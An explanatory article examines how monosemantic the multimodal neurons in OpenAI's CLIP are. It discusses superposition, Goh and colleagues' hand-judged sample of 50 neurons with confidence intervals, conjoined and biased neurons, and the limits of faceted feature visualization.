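# How monosemantic CLIP's multimodal neurons really are

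## What are CLIP's multimodal neurons, and what would make one monosemantic?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that match images with text. OpenAI announced it in January 2021. Two months later, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported finding single units in the image-processing half of CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms, which they called multimodal neurons. One of them fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider".

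A network made only of units like that would be easy to inspect, because one could list what each unit detects and use the list to see what the network has found in a picture. A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to two or more unrelated concepts is polysemantic. CLIP has both kinds. How many it has of each depends on what evidence one accepts and which of the network's internal numbers one counts as neurons.

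### How CLIP works

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

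The training is contrastive, meaning the network learns by comparing right pairings with wrong ones. Each step takes a batch of N images and their N captions. The encoders produce a vector for every image and caption, and the program computes the cosine similarity of all N × N possible pairings. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Training raises the similarity of the N original pairs and lowers the similarity of the other N² − N. With N = 32,768, each step compares about 1.07 billion pairings. Radford and colleagues first tried to make the network predict the words of each caption, which is harder than picking out the right caption. Switching to matching whole texts made learning about four times as efficient.

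Users who want to sort pictures supply their own categories as text, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", because this procedure doesn't fix a list of categories. The program then picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's vector, a method called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures that CLIP didn't use. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) reports that CLIP encoders also provide the image input for LLaVA, a chat model that answers questions about pictures, and serve as components in 3-D learning and image generation.

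Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models, using two designs for the image encoder. Five use a ResNet, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. The other three use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and passes information between them through attention. Goh and colleagues worked mostly on RN50x4, a ResNet named for using roughly four times the compute of a ResNet-50.

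### The Spider-Man neuron

The Spider-Man neuron is unit 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the text "spider". CLIP's caption encoder plays no role in this response, so "multimodal" means that the image encoder has learned to recognize a written word as well as the thing it names. Goh and colleagues contrast the neuron with a face detector from an older image classifier, Inception v1, which responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

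The name "multimodal neurons" comes from a comparison with neuroscience. In 2005 a team led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga described a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP should develop similar neurons because captions are about topics, so a network that processes them tends to learn topic features. For the two encoders' outputs to match, either the text encoder must lose those features or the image encoder must learn visual counterparts. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, always in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet.

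The Spider-Man neuron may not represent a single concept. OpenAI's summary of the discovery says that both spiders and Spider-Man activate it, and it also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man comics and films. These could be counted as one theme, or as an arachnid, a superhero and a fictional universe. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists use for similar cells, because they feared it would invite overinterpretation. They preferred to think of a visual counterpart to a topic. Most of the 50 neurons they classified by hand looked interpretable to them, but their use of "interpretable" allows for a good deal of breadth.

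### Three things that researchers call neurons

Later work on CLIP uses "neuron" for three kinds of unit, and results for one kind may not hold for another.

Unit 244 is one of about 2,560 channels in the last convolutional block of RN50x4, a ResNet. Each channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each location in the picture, and a ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. An attention-pooling layer then merges the grids from all the channels into the single vector that CLIP compares with text.

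In a vision transformer, the nearest equivalent is a unit in an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each patch separately after every attention step. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies these units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

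In the third usage, a neuron is a single coordinate, or entry, of the residual stream vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and other institutions recorded the stream after several layers of a large CLIP vision transformer. They used its coordinates as the baseline for measuring sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations through a few active units at a time.

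The difference matters because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis. ResNet channels and MLP units both have one. If a concept lies along one of these axes, the nonlinearity can cut off weak false signals for that concept alone. This gives training some incentive to put concepts there, but Elhage and colleagues stress that concepts often fail to line up with the axes anyway.

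The residual stream of a transformer lacks the incentive. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, apply the reverse rotation in every matrix, and obtain a network that computes exactly the same function with entirely different coordinates. Nothing in the design favours one set of axes over another. One would then expect a concept to spread over all d coordinates, with a share of about 1/√d of its magnitude on each. For this reason Elhage and colleagues normally reserve the word "neuron" for units with a privileged basis, and on their usage a residual-stream coordinate would not count as one. (The ResNet has residual connections too, but a ReLU follows each of them, so its channels keep their special axes.)

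Trained transformers do not quite follow this theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer some 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values. They also computed the kurtosis of the activations, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same activations at random. After ruling out rounding errors and the network's normalization layers, they provisionally attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so makes its updates depend on the choice of axes. Radford and colleagues also trained CLIP with Adam, so its residual coordinates may show some of the same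 alignment. But extreme values on an axis do not show that the axis represents a concept. Residual coordinates, the third kind of neuron, still have the weakest claim to carry meaning, and it would not be surprising to find that they are polysemantic.

### Facets, concepts and superposition

A facet is one distinct category of image that activates a neuron. A neuron is monosemantic if all its facets belong to one concept, however different they look. Goh and colleagues give the example of a grocery-store detector that fires for both the outside and the inside of shops. It is not polysemantic, because both facets belong to the same concept. They contrast it with a unit in Inception v1 that responds to cars and to cats' heads, which no single concept covers.

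The weak point of the definition is the word "concept". Elhage and colleagues tried to define the closely related idea of a feature and said they had no definition they were confident in. Defining a feature as whatever people can understand excludes things a network might detect that people have no name for, while allowing any function of the input lets in mixtures such as cat-plus-car. They settled loosely on defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. For unit 244, the test would be whether a much larger CLIP would give spiders and Spider-Man separate neurons. Nobody can tell this from the images that activate unit 244, so even careful people looking at the same images will disagree about borderline neurons.

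The leading explanation for why a network would mix unrelated concepts in one neuron is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. CLIP has a use for these extra directions, since the list of search queries behind its training data had 500,000 entries and the last block of RN50x4 has only 2,560 channels. The gap is wide, though not every query names a separate visual concept.

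Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Call them A, B and C, and give them directions 120 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The cosine between any two directions is −1/2. Suppose a picture contains A alone, at strength 1. The two-dimensional layer then holds A's direction, and measuring that vector along the three directions in turn gives:

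- 1 for A
- −1/2 for B
- −1/2 for C

A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the right concept despite having fewer dimensions than concepts. If A and B appear together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the network recovers the right two concepts but at half their proper strength. If all three appear, their directions cancel and the layer represents none of them. The scheme therefore works only when the concepts rarely appear together. When they are equally important and equally rare, the equilateral triangle is the best arrangement.

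The triangle shows overlapping directions, but its axes have no ReLU, so it doesn't show what happens to individual neurons. To study that, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When each feature was present in roughly 20 to 50% of inputs, three features in the best network had a neuron each and three more, which we can call A, B and C, shared the remaining two. In simplified form, the code is (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The first neuron fires for A and C, and the second for B and C, so each is polysemantic, although the pair together identifies the feature without ambiguity. All five neurons were monosemantic when features were more common, and none were when each feature was present in only 5 to 8% of inputs.

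A layer can therefore contain both clean and mixed neurons, so a few clean examples are weak evidence about the rest. The results also suggest that common concepts are more likely than rare ones to get their own neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theory of deep learning, also treats rare concepts as the natural candidates for superposition. How well this describes CLIP has to be tested, since Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalizes from their toy networks to real ones.

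A neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Two concepts fit easily in two dimensions, but if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both coordinates respond to both concepts. This is normally expected in a residual stream, even one with enough dimensions for every concept. A concept also doesn't need its own neuron. CLIP can often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and found none. They supposed that the information lies along a direction that combines many units, or in a more complicated structure.

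### Three standards for a single neuron

Even after agreeing on what counts as a concept and which kind of neuron is in question, one has to decide which aspect of the neuron must be single for it to be monosemantic. The literature on CLIP uses three standards for this, often without distinguishing them.

The easiest standard of monosemanticity to apply is whether the few images that activate a neuron most, its exemplars, share a concept. Researchers find these exemplars by running a large collection of images through the network. A stricter standard is whether all the images that activate the neuron share a concept, including those that activate it only weakly. The third standard considers only the neuron's effect, and is met if the neuron's contribution to CLIP's output pushes the image vector towards texts about one concept.

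A neuron can pass the first test and fail the other two. Suppose a ReLU neuron's activation equals the strength of Spider-Man in a picture, or 0.4 times the strength of tulips. Spider-Man appears in one picture in 1,000 and tulips in one in 100, never together, and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every picture that activates the neuron above 0.4 shows Spider-Man, so anyone who looks at the 20 pictures that activate it most will call it a Spider-Man neuron. But tulips account for 96% of the pictures that activate it below 0.4, and 91% of all the pictures that activate it. If the neuron's outgoing weights also push the image vector equally towards "Spider-Man" and "bicycle", then half of its contribution is about bicycles even when the picture shows Spider-Man perfectly, and other neurons have to cancel that half.

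The numbers are invented, but each part of the example has a counterpart in CLIP. Weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones in CLIP's neurons, because an activation's frequency falls roughly exponentially with its size. Goh and colleagues found that the kind of picture that activates a neuron sometimes changes abruptly between medium and strong activations. Gandelsman and colleagues describe an MLP unit whose output pushes the image vector towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". In the ResNet models, a channel's signal reaches the output through many attention heads (parallel parts of the attention-pooling layer), each of which transforms it differently. Bu and Gandelsman found that a single direction does not fully capture what one channel contributes.

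The second standard includes the first, because a neuron that responds only to its concept over the whole activation range must also do so at its strongest activations. The third is independent of both. A neuron could fire only for spiders and still push the output towards two unrelated texts, or it could fire for two unrelated things and push the output towards only one text. An exemplar study and an output study can therefore give opposite results for the same neuron and both be correct.

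## How many looked clean to the researchers who found them?

In 2021 Goh and colleagues checked 50 ResNet channels by hand and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. They relied mostly on whatever activated each neuron strongly, so the figures apply to the easiest of the three standards, that a neuron's exemplars share a concept.

A trained network's weights stay fixed, so these observations still describe the models the team studied. OpenAI also released the weights of RN50x4 for others to examine. But the methods date from 2021 and depended on people looking at pictures and naming what they saw.

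### How the team examined a neuron

The simplest evidence was a neuron's exemplars. Michael Petrov, a member of the team, built the tool that collected them, and he and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man neuron while looking through its results. Exemplars are easy to read but can mislead, because the pictures share more than one feature. If every spider in a collection sits on a web, researchers cannot tell from the exemplars whether the neuron responds to the spider or to the web.

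Feature visualization gets around this by making a new picture. A program starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. If the finished picture has eight legs and no web, the web probably didn't contribute much to the neuron's activation. The technique works poorly on neurons with several facets, since it tends to blend them into nonsense or draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore devised a faceted version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text.

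The team also drew English words as images and noted which ones activated each neuron most. Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021), in *clip enrichment circuits*, describe a version of this method step by step. They studied RN50, a smaller CLIP ResNet, with guidance from Chelsea Voss, who had tested words for the original paper. They drew a word on an image of 224 × 224 pixels, ran it through the network and averaged each channel's grid of activations into one number. The channel that "Trump" activated most responds to text of any kind, so they drew the meaningless string "eeeeee", subtracted each channel's response to it, and ranked the channels by the difference. This brought out channels that respond to the word's meaning. (The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of words for a single channel, because every word loses the same amount.) They repeated the procedure for the 10,000 most common English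 words.

Goh and colleagues published a diagram of selected neurons from four CLIP models, sorted into families such as regions, emotions, brands and art styles. They labeled each neuron after looking at visualizations of it and hundreds of stimuli that activate it. The diagram gives a good idea of what kinds of neurons CLIP contains but not of their proportions, because the team chose which neurons to include.

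### The sample of 50 neurons

The team sorted 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer into three classes. They found 38 interpretable neurons (76%), 9 polysemantic neurons whose separate facets were interpretable (18%), and 3 neurons they could not yet interpret (6%).

Goh and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the same interval, where p is the observed share and n is the sample size. With p = 0.76 and n = 50, the margin is 0.118 and the interval is 0.642 to 0.878.

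They gave no interval for the polysemantic share. The same formula gives 7% to 29%, but it works poorly for small counts, and its lower limit for the three uninterpretable neurons falls below zero. Wilson's method is more reliable here. Its interval contains every possible true share that is consistent with the observed count.

| Class | Neurons | Share | 95% interval, textbook formula | 95% interval, Wilson's method |
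|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% | 64% to 88% | 63% to 86% |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable facets | 9 | 18% | 7% to 29% | 10% to 31% |
| Uninterpretable | 3 | 6% | −1% to 13% | 2% to 16% |

If the sample is typical of RN50x4, between 250 and 790 of the roughly 2,560 channels in its last block are polysemantic. Even 250 is a lot for anyone hoping to read the layer as a list of concepts. The estimate is loose because Goh and colleagues do not state which of the four models the 50 neurons came from, or whether they drew them at random, as both formulas assume.

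These intervals account only for chance in which neurons were sampled. They leave out disagreement between judges, which could easily matter as much. Each neuron counts for two percentage points, so a stricter judge who rejected six of the 38 would lower the interpretable share by 12 points, about the same as the margin of error. Goh and colleagues report no independent raters and no rate of agreement. They also don't say how many stray images a neuron could respond to and still count as interpretable.

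Their count of region neurons shows how much such a threshold can matter. In RN50x4 they found 64 neurons, or 2.5%, whose five top words were all geographic. This missed neurons whose top words only imply a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, so they made a broader estimate of about 4% on a conservative definition and up to 8% on a liberal one. The difference depended on borderline cases, including polysemantic neurons with one regional facet and neurons for which a region is a secondary theme. Since the count can double even for a category as familiar as geography, a count of "interpretable" neurons could also vary a lot.

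Some of the neurons the researchers describe would be hard to classify under any threshold. One responds to waste containers, to the words "trash" and "garbage", and to necklaces. Another responds to Hitler's face, Nazi symbols and, more loosely, German food. Nobody outside the team can tell whether either neuron was in the sample or how the team would have classified it, because they published only the three percentages for the sample.

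The check also lacked a control, such as 50 random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer) judged in the same way. People are good at finding themes in a page of pictures, so without a control one can't tell how much of the 76% comes from CLIP and how much from the people looking. Goh and colleagues say that single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but they offer this as a qualitative impression from their own experience.

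The sample covers only the final convolutional layer of the ResNet models, so it provides no estimate for earlier layers, transformer MLP units or residual-stream coordinates. Bu and Gandelsman later studied the same kind of channel in a larger CLIP ResNet, RN50x16, using a measurement instead of human judgment. For each channel, they took the ten images to which it contributed most and measured how spread out CLIP's vectors for those images were. They did the same for each pairing of a channel with an attention head and found far more tight clusters among the pairs. But there are 48 pairs for every channel, so the higher count is not very informative, and some pairs were still polysemantic.

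### Conjoined neurons

Polysemantic neurons are common in vision networks, but Goh and colleagues noticed that the concepts mixed in CLIP's polysemantic neurons often seem linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group look alike even though they name things that look different. Goh and colleagues called such neurons conjoined, because the concepts overlap superficially in one facet and then diverge.

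The researchers had previously recognized two explanations for a neuron that seems to mix concepts. It may detect something the concepts share, in which case it isn't really polysemantic, or it may respond to two independent things. For the car-and-cat neuron in Inception v1, feature visualization produced a complete cat's head, whiskers included, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. This ruled out the possibility that the neuron was only detecting a similarity between cats' eyes and headlights. A conjoined neuron falls between the two explanations. "Actor" and "velociraptor" have similar endings, which a network that reads text could easily confuse, but a photograph of an actor has no special resemblance to a dinosaur.

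Goh and colleagues suggest three possible causes:

- The neuron is left over from early in training, when CLIP could not yet tell the two words apart.
- CLIP still has trouble telling them apart in some pictures, for example when the lettering is very large.
- Merging them is an efficient way to pack more concepts into the layer, as in superposition.

Goh and colleagues proposed these causes without testing them, but experiments could tell them apart. If the neuron is a leftover, saved copies of the network from early in training should show the neuron responding to both words before it responds to pictures of either thing. If the words are still hard to distinguish, CLIP should confuse them more often in the difficult pictures. The packing explanation requires neither result, but it suggests that the merged concepts seldom appear in the same image.

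Other results in the same paper make a link through spelling plausible. The final layer contains neurons for spelling itself, such as one for words ending in "-ing". The team also built a vector for each word by recording the neurons' activations on an image of the written word and subtracting the average over many words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which are related mainly in spelling. The layer as a whole therefore mixes spelling and meaning, so some single neurons might too.

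The links may still be coincidences, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge, because each concept has many facets, and some could happen to overlap. Suppose a neuron mixes two unrelated concepts and ten words go with each, giving 100 pairs of words. If one random pair in 100 looks alike, the chance of finding at least one such pair is 63%, so most mixed neurons would seem to have a link. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few striking examples can't rule out coincidence. To test for it, one would need to count the links in a random set of polysemantic neurons and compare the result with randomly paired concepts.

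Hough, Liu and Ryan found that one channel in the last layer of RN50 responds to two things with no obvious link, the written word "you" and bloody wounds. That layer adds the output of the last convolution to a copy of the previous block's output, which arrives through a shortcut. The channel's response to "you" comes through the shortcut, and its response to wounds comes from the convolution. When they ran the network on pictures optimized for the channel, the shortcut supplied 99.66% of the signal, and all the channel's exemplars showed "you". Anyone who judged the channel by exemplars alone would have called it clean. Goh and colleagues had other evidence, but their 18% could be too low if some second concepts are this faint.

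Hough, Liu and Ryan conjecture that a proper multimodal neuron might form in the same way, when a detector for the written name "Trump" and a detector for Trump's face combine in one unit. If so, a similar circuit can produce a monosemantic or a polysemantic neuron, depending on whether its two inputs represent the same concept. They found that merging at this last stage was uncommon, since about 86% of channels received more than 90% of their signal through the shortcut. They were unsure how accurate this measure was, and concepts may also merge in earlier layers.

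### Does association count against a neuron?

The neurons that Goh and colleagues presented as interpretable also respond to things outside their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, though more weakly, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. The team therefore compared them to topic features rather than concept neurons. The comparison comes from word embeddings, which give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. A feature of these embeddings tends to cover a whole subject, including people and things that writers mention together. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron for a person as a landscape of associations in which that person is the tallest peak.

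They contrasted this with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Real human brain cells seem to be less exclusive. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, show a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They think the cell reflects an association the patient had learned from experience. Other researchers have proposed that visual similarity explains some responses of this kind instead. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the cells in that work responded after 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception, and that the experimenters showed each picture only once. The dispute is unresolved, but neuroscientists evidently use "concept cell" for cells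 that respond to associated people, so weak responses to Michelle Obama would not by themselves rule out calling a CLIP neuron one.

The Obama neuron might not count as monosemantic, because Barack isn't the only Obama it responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, defines a monosemantic neuron as one that activates if and only if a certain feature is present, so the Obama neuron isn't a monosemantic detector of Barack Obama. But the Obamas are plainly related, so the neuron isn't polysemantic either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who used the broader term "multifaceted" for neurons that respond to many types of feature.

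The topic "Obama" covers the whole family, so one could call it the neuron's concept. But almost any two things are associated in some way, so with enough ingenuity one can find a topic that covers both. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives two clear cases: a neuron for knives, forks and spoons, which have a shared meaning, and a neuron for dice and poetry, which don't. It concedes, though, that "shared meaning" is still subjective.

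CLIP also learned some associations from its training data that people would reject. Goh and colleagues report a neuron that responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". In the word vectors they built from the layer's activations, "Muslims" was closer to "terrorist" than any other word that didn't contain "terror", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. They present the neuron as an example of bias. Terrorism and Islam are different concepts, so the neuron has one topic only if a topic is whatever the network has learned to associate. Someone who labelled it "terrorism" and used it to screen pictures would also flag pictures of the word "Islam".

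It therefore seems best to treat association as a matter of degree. One neuron may respond less and less as pictures get further from its main subject, while another responds strongly to dice and to poetry but to nothing in between. Calling both polysemantic would hide this difference, though the first is not strictly monosemantic either. On this view, the 38 neurons that passed in 2021 each had a recognizable topic, but probably far fewer respond to only one concept, since Goh and colleagues describe weaker responses to associated things as typical of the neurons they found.

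## Can faceted visualization tell one concept with many forms from several unrelated concepts?

Faceted visualization can show that a neuron responds to several distinct things, but not whether those things belong to one concept. It also can't rule out facets that nobody looked for. It is therefore better for finding neurons that respond to unrelated concepts than for confirming that a neuron represents only one. Goh and colleagues developed the method for ResNet channels in CLIP, but the reasoning they applied to its results comes from earlier work on channels in Inception v1.

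### Drawing a picture for a neuron

If feature visualization changes the pixels only to raise a neuron's activation, it produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to the technique, describes this noise as a neural network's optical illusion. Researchers therefore maximize the activation minus a penalty for looking unnatural. One common penalty is total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot. Many programs also shift the image slightly at random before each step, so that the optimization doesn't favour patterns that work only at one exact position.

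If these constraints are too weak, the picture is noise, but if they are too strong, they may supply some of the content. For example, a program that could draw only realistic street scenes would put a road under every wheel, whether or not the neuron responds to roads.

Optimized images can reveal things that dataset examples don't show. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responded to flowers, although none of its nine strongest images contained any. The optimized images partly showed this response. In CLIP, one of the first visualizations of a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which Goh and colleagues had never heard of. They learned that it was a South African television drama.

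### Why several facets spoil the picture

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) illustrates the difficulty using an output neuron that detects bell peppers. The neuron responds to red and green peppers, alone or in groups. Since any of these raises its activation, the program may develop one part of the image towards a red pepper and another towards a green one, producing a jumble of fragments. Starting again from different noise doesn't help much, because the program usually arrives at the same picture, as earlier researchers had found.

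Sometimes only one facet appears. Goh and colleagues suspect that this happens when the facets inhibit each other. Suppose a neuron detects dog heads facing left, with strength a, and facing right, with strength b. If its activation is a + b, a picture with both heads at strength 1 gives an activation of 2 and a picture with one head gives 1, so the program draws both. If each direction suppresses the other, the activation may be closer to |a − b|. Both heads together then give 0, so the program draws only one.

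Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by changing the starting image. They sorted the images that activate a neuron into clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimization from that blurred average instead of noise. For a grocery-store neuron, this gave separate pictures of a shop front, a cashier and rows of produce. *Feature Visualization* instead generates several pictures at once and rewards them for differing from each other. This is simpler, but rewarding difference can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

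### Steering towards a theme

Faceted visualization works from a theme that the researcher chooses, in three steps:

1. Collect images of the theme, such as faces, and a set of generic natural images.
2. Run both sets through the lower layers of the network and train a linear probe to tell them apart. (A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.)
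3. Starting from an arbitrary image, change the pixels to maximize

f(g(x)) + w·(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

The image is x, and g is the part of the network up to the layer where the probe sits, so g(x) is the list of activations at that layer. The function f is the rest of the computation, from that layer up to the neuron. The first term, f(g(x)), is the neuron's activation, and maximizing it alone would be ordinary feature visualization. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) lists how fast the neuron's activation rises as each lower-layer activation increases. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The probe's weights are w, and the dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results.

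It would be simpler to maximize f(g(x)) + w·g(x), but this rewards anything typical of the theme, including features unrelated to the neuron. Suppose that many face photographs have a plain backdrop, so the probe gives a weight of 1 to both a smile detector and a backdrop detector, and each has an activation of 3. The neuron responds to happiness, so its activation rises by 2 for each unit of the smile detector's activation and doesn't change with the backdrop detector's. The simpler theme term is 3 + 3 = 6, and half of it comes from the backdrop. With the gradient included, the term is 3 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 6, and all of it comes from the smile, so drawing a backdrop no longer increases it. Goh and colleagues found that the gradient version gave far better pictures, and they also explain this by saying that the gradient filters out components that don't contribute to the neuron.

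The formula also means that a clear face in the finished picture is not proof that the neuron responds strongly to faces. This is easiest to see if f is linear. The neuron's activation is then a sum of terms vᵢgᵢ, where vᵢ is its weight on lower-layer activation gᵢ, and the whole objective becomes the sum of (1 + wᵢ)vᵢgᵢ. The theme therefore rescales the neuron's existing weights. The filter works because a weight of zero stays zero. But a face feature with a neuron weight of only 0.1 and a probe weight of 20 gets a new weight of 2.1, more than twice that of a feature with a neuron weight of 1 and a probe weight of 0. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a guide. Finding out how strongly the neuron responds to faces requires measuring its activation on the picture and on photographs of faces.

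CLIP's emotion neurons show the method at its best. They respond to facial expressions, body language, drawings and words, which are hard to show in one image. With the theme set to faces, the pictures show smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock, depending on the neuron. For the surprise neuron, setting the theme to text produces words of shock, similar to slang such as "OMG!", which also activates it. The face and the words come from separate optimizations but express the same emotion, which is decent evidence that they are forms of one concept. However, a person has to notice the agreement. The team also chose whichever ordinary or faceted picture best illustrated each neuron in its published diagram, so the diagram doesn't show how often the facets agree.

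### The cat-or-car test

Before CLIP, several of the same researchers had used visualizations to study the car-and-cat neuron of Inception v1, unit 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* applied its diversity method to this neuron and obtained cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The pictures contained whiskers and furry legs, which would not raise the activation of a unit that detected only what eyes and headlights have in common. Since the program adds details mainly because they raise the activation, Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to two separate things.

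This argument is sound but limited, because the diversity method can add details of its own. However, dataset images that activate the unit contain the same mixture of animal faces and car bodies, so the two kinds of evidence together make the conclusion fairly safe.

The test shows only that a neuron detects "A or B", though. The dog-head detector in Inception v1 would pass it too, because the network processes left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways over three layers and then joins them in one unit. Nobody would call that unit polysemantic, because both cases are dog heads. Olah and colleagues therefore treat polysemantic neurons as multifaceted neurons whose cases are unrelated. The pictures look equally coherent for both kinds, so a person has to judge that dogs facing left and right are related and that cats and cars aren't.

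The network's wiring can provide some of the evidence missing from a picture of the final neuron. In one layer of Inception v1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects only cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This looks like storage of unrelated concepts in shared neurons, since the network had already separated cars and then mixed them in again. The dog-head pathways, by contrast, mirror each other at every step before they merge.

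The test is harder to apply to conjoined neurons, because they may detect a mixture of a shared feature and separate things, and the test allows for only one or the other. Consider the neuron for actors and velociraptors. With text as the theme, the program might draw just the letters that the two words share, which would suggest a shared feature. With faces as the theme it might draw an actor, and with animals a dinosaur, which would suggest two separate detectors. Each result would be right for its own theme, but anyone who tried only text could miss the mixture. The pictures also wouldn't show how the mixture arose, since a leftover from early training and an efficient way of packing concepts could look the same.

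### Facets that nobody asked for

The themes Goh and colleagues name include faces, poses, text, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. These cover a lot of ordinary photographs, but none of them is jewellery, and the neuron for waste containers also responds to necklaces. Other evidence revealed the necklaces, but a facet absent from both the themes and the exemplars would stay hidden.

Sorting the images that activate a neuron, as Nguyen and colleagues did, avoids the need to choose themes. *PURE* (2024) applies a similar idea to ResNets. It splits the 100 images that activate each neuron most strongly into two clusters and measures how much more alike the images within a cluster are. For most neurons the images were somewhat more alike, but dividing almost any collection into two groups of similar images has this effect. The increase was considerably larger for a few hundred of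 2,048 neurons, which suggests that they are polysemantic. The number of clusters also matters, because one neuron seemed to have three meanings that two clusters did not separate well.

*DUNE* (2026) sorts locations within images, or patches in a vision transformer, so it can separate two concepts that appear in the same photograph. It assumes that all of a neuron's concepts appear among its strongest activations. The channel for "you" and bloody wounds that Hough, Liu and Ryan found in CLIP violates this assumption, because all its exemplars showed the word "you". Collecting more activations would help, as *DUNE* points out, because a larger set includes weaker ones.

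Even a complete list of a neuron's facets would not show whether they form one concept. For example, the grocery-store neuron is an output neuron trained to detect grocery stores, so we know the right answer. Some of its facets show rows of fruit. When Nguyen and colleagues gave two of these pictures back to the network, its top labels were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Someone who judged by appearance alone might conclude that the neuron detects two unrelated concepts, fruit and buildings.

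### How far the pictures can be trusted

All of this assumes that a visualization shows what the neuron responds to in ordinary images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that this assumption can fail. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. They could use such circuits to make the visualizations of Inception v1's output units show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. There is no reason to suspect such sabotage in CLIP.

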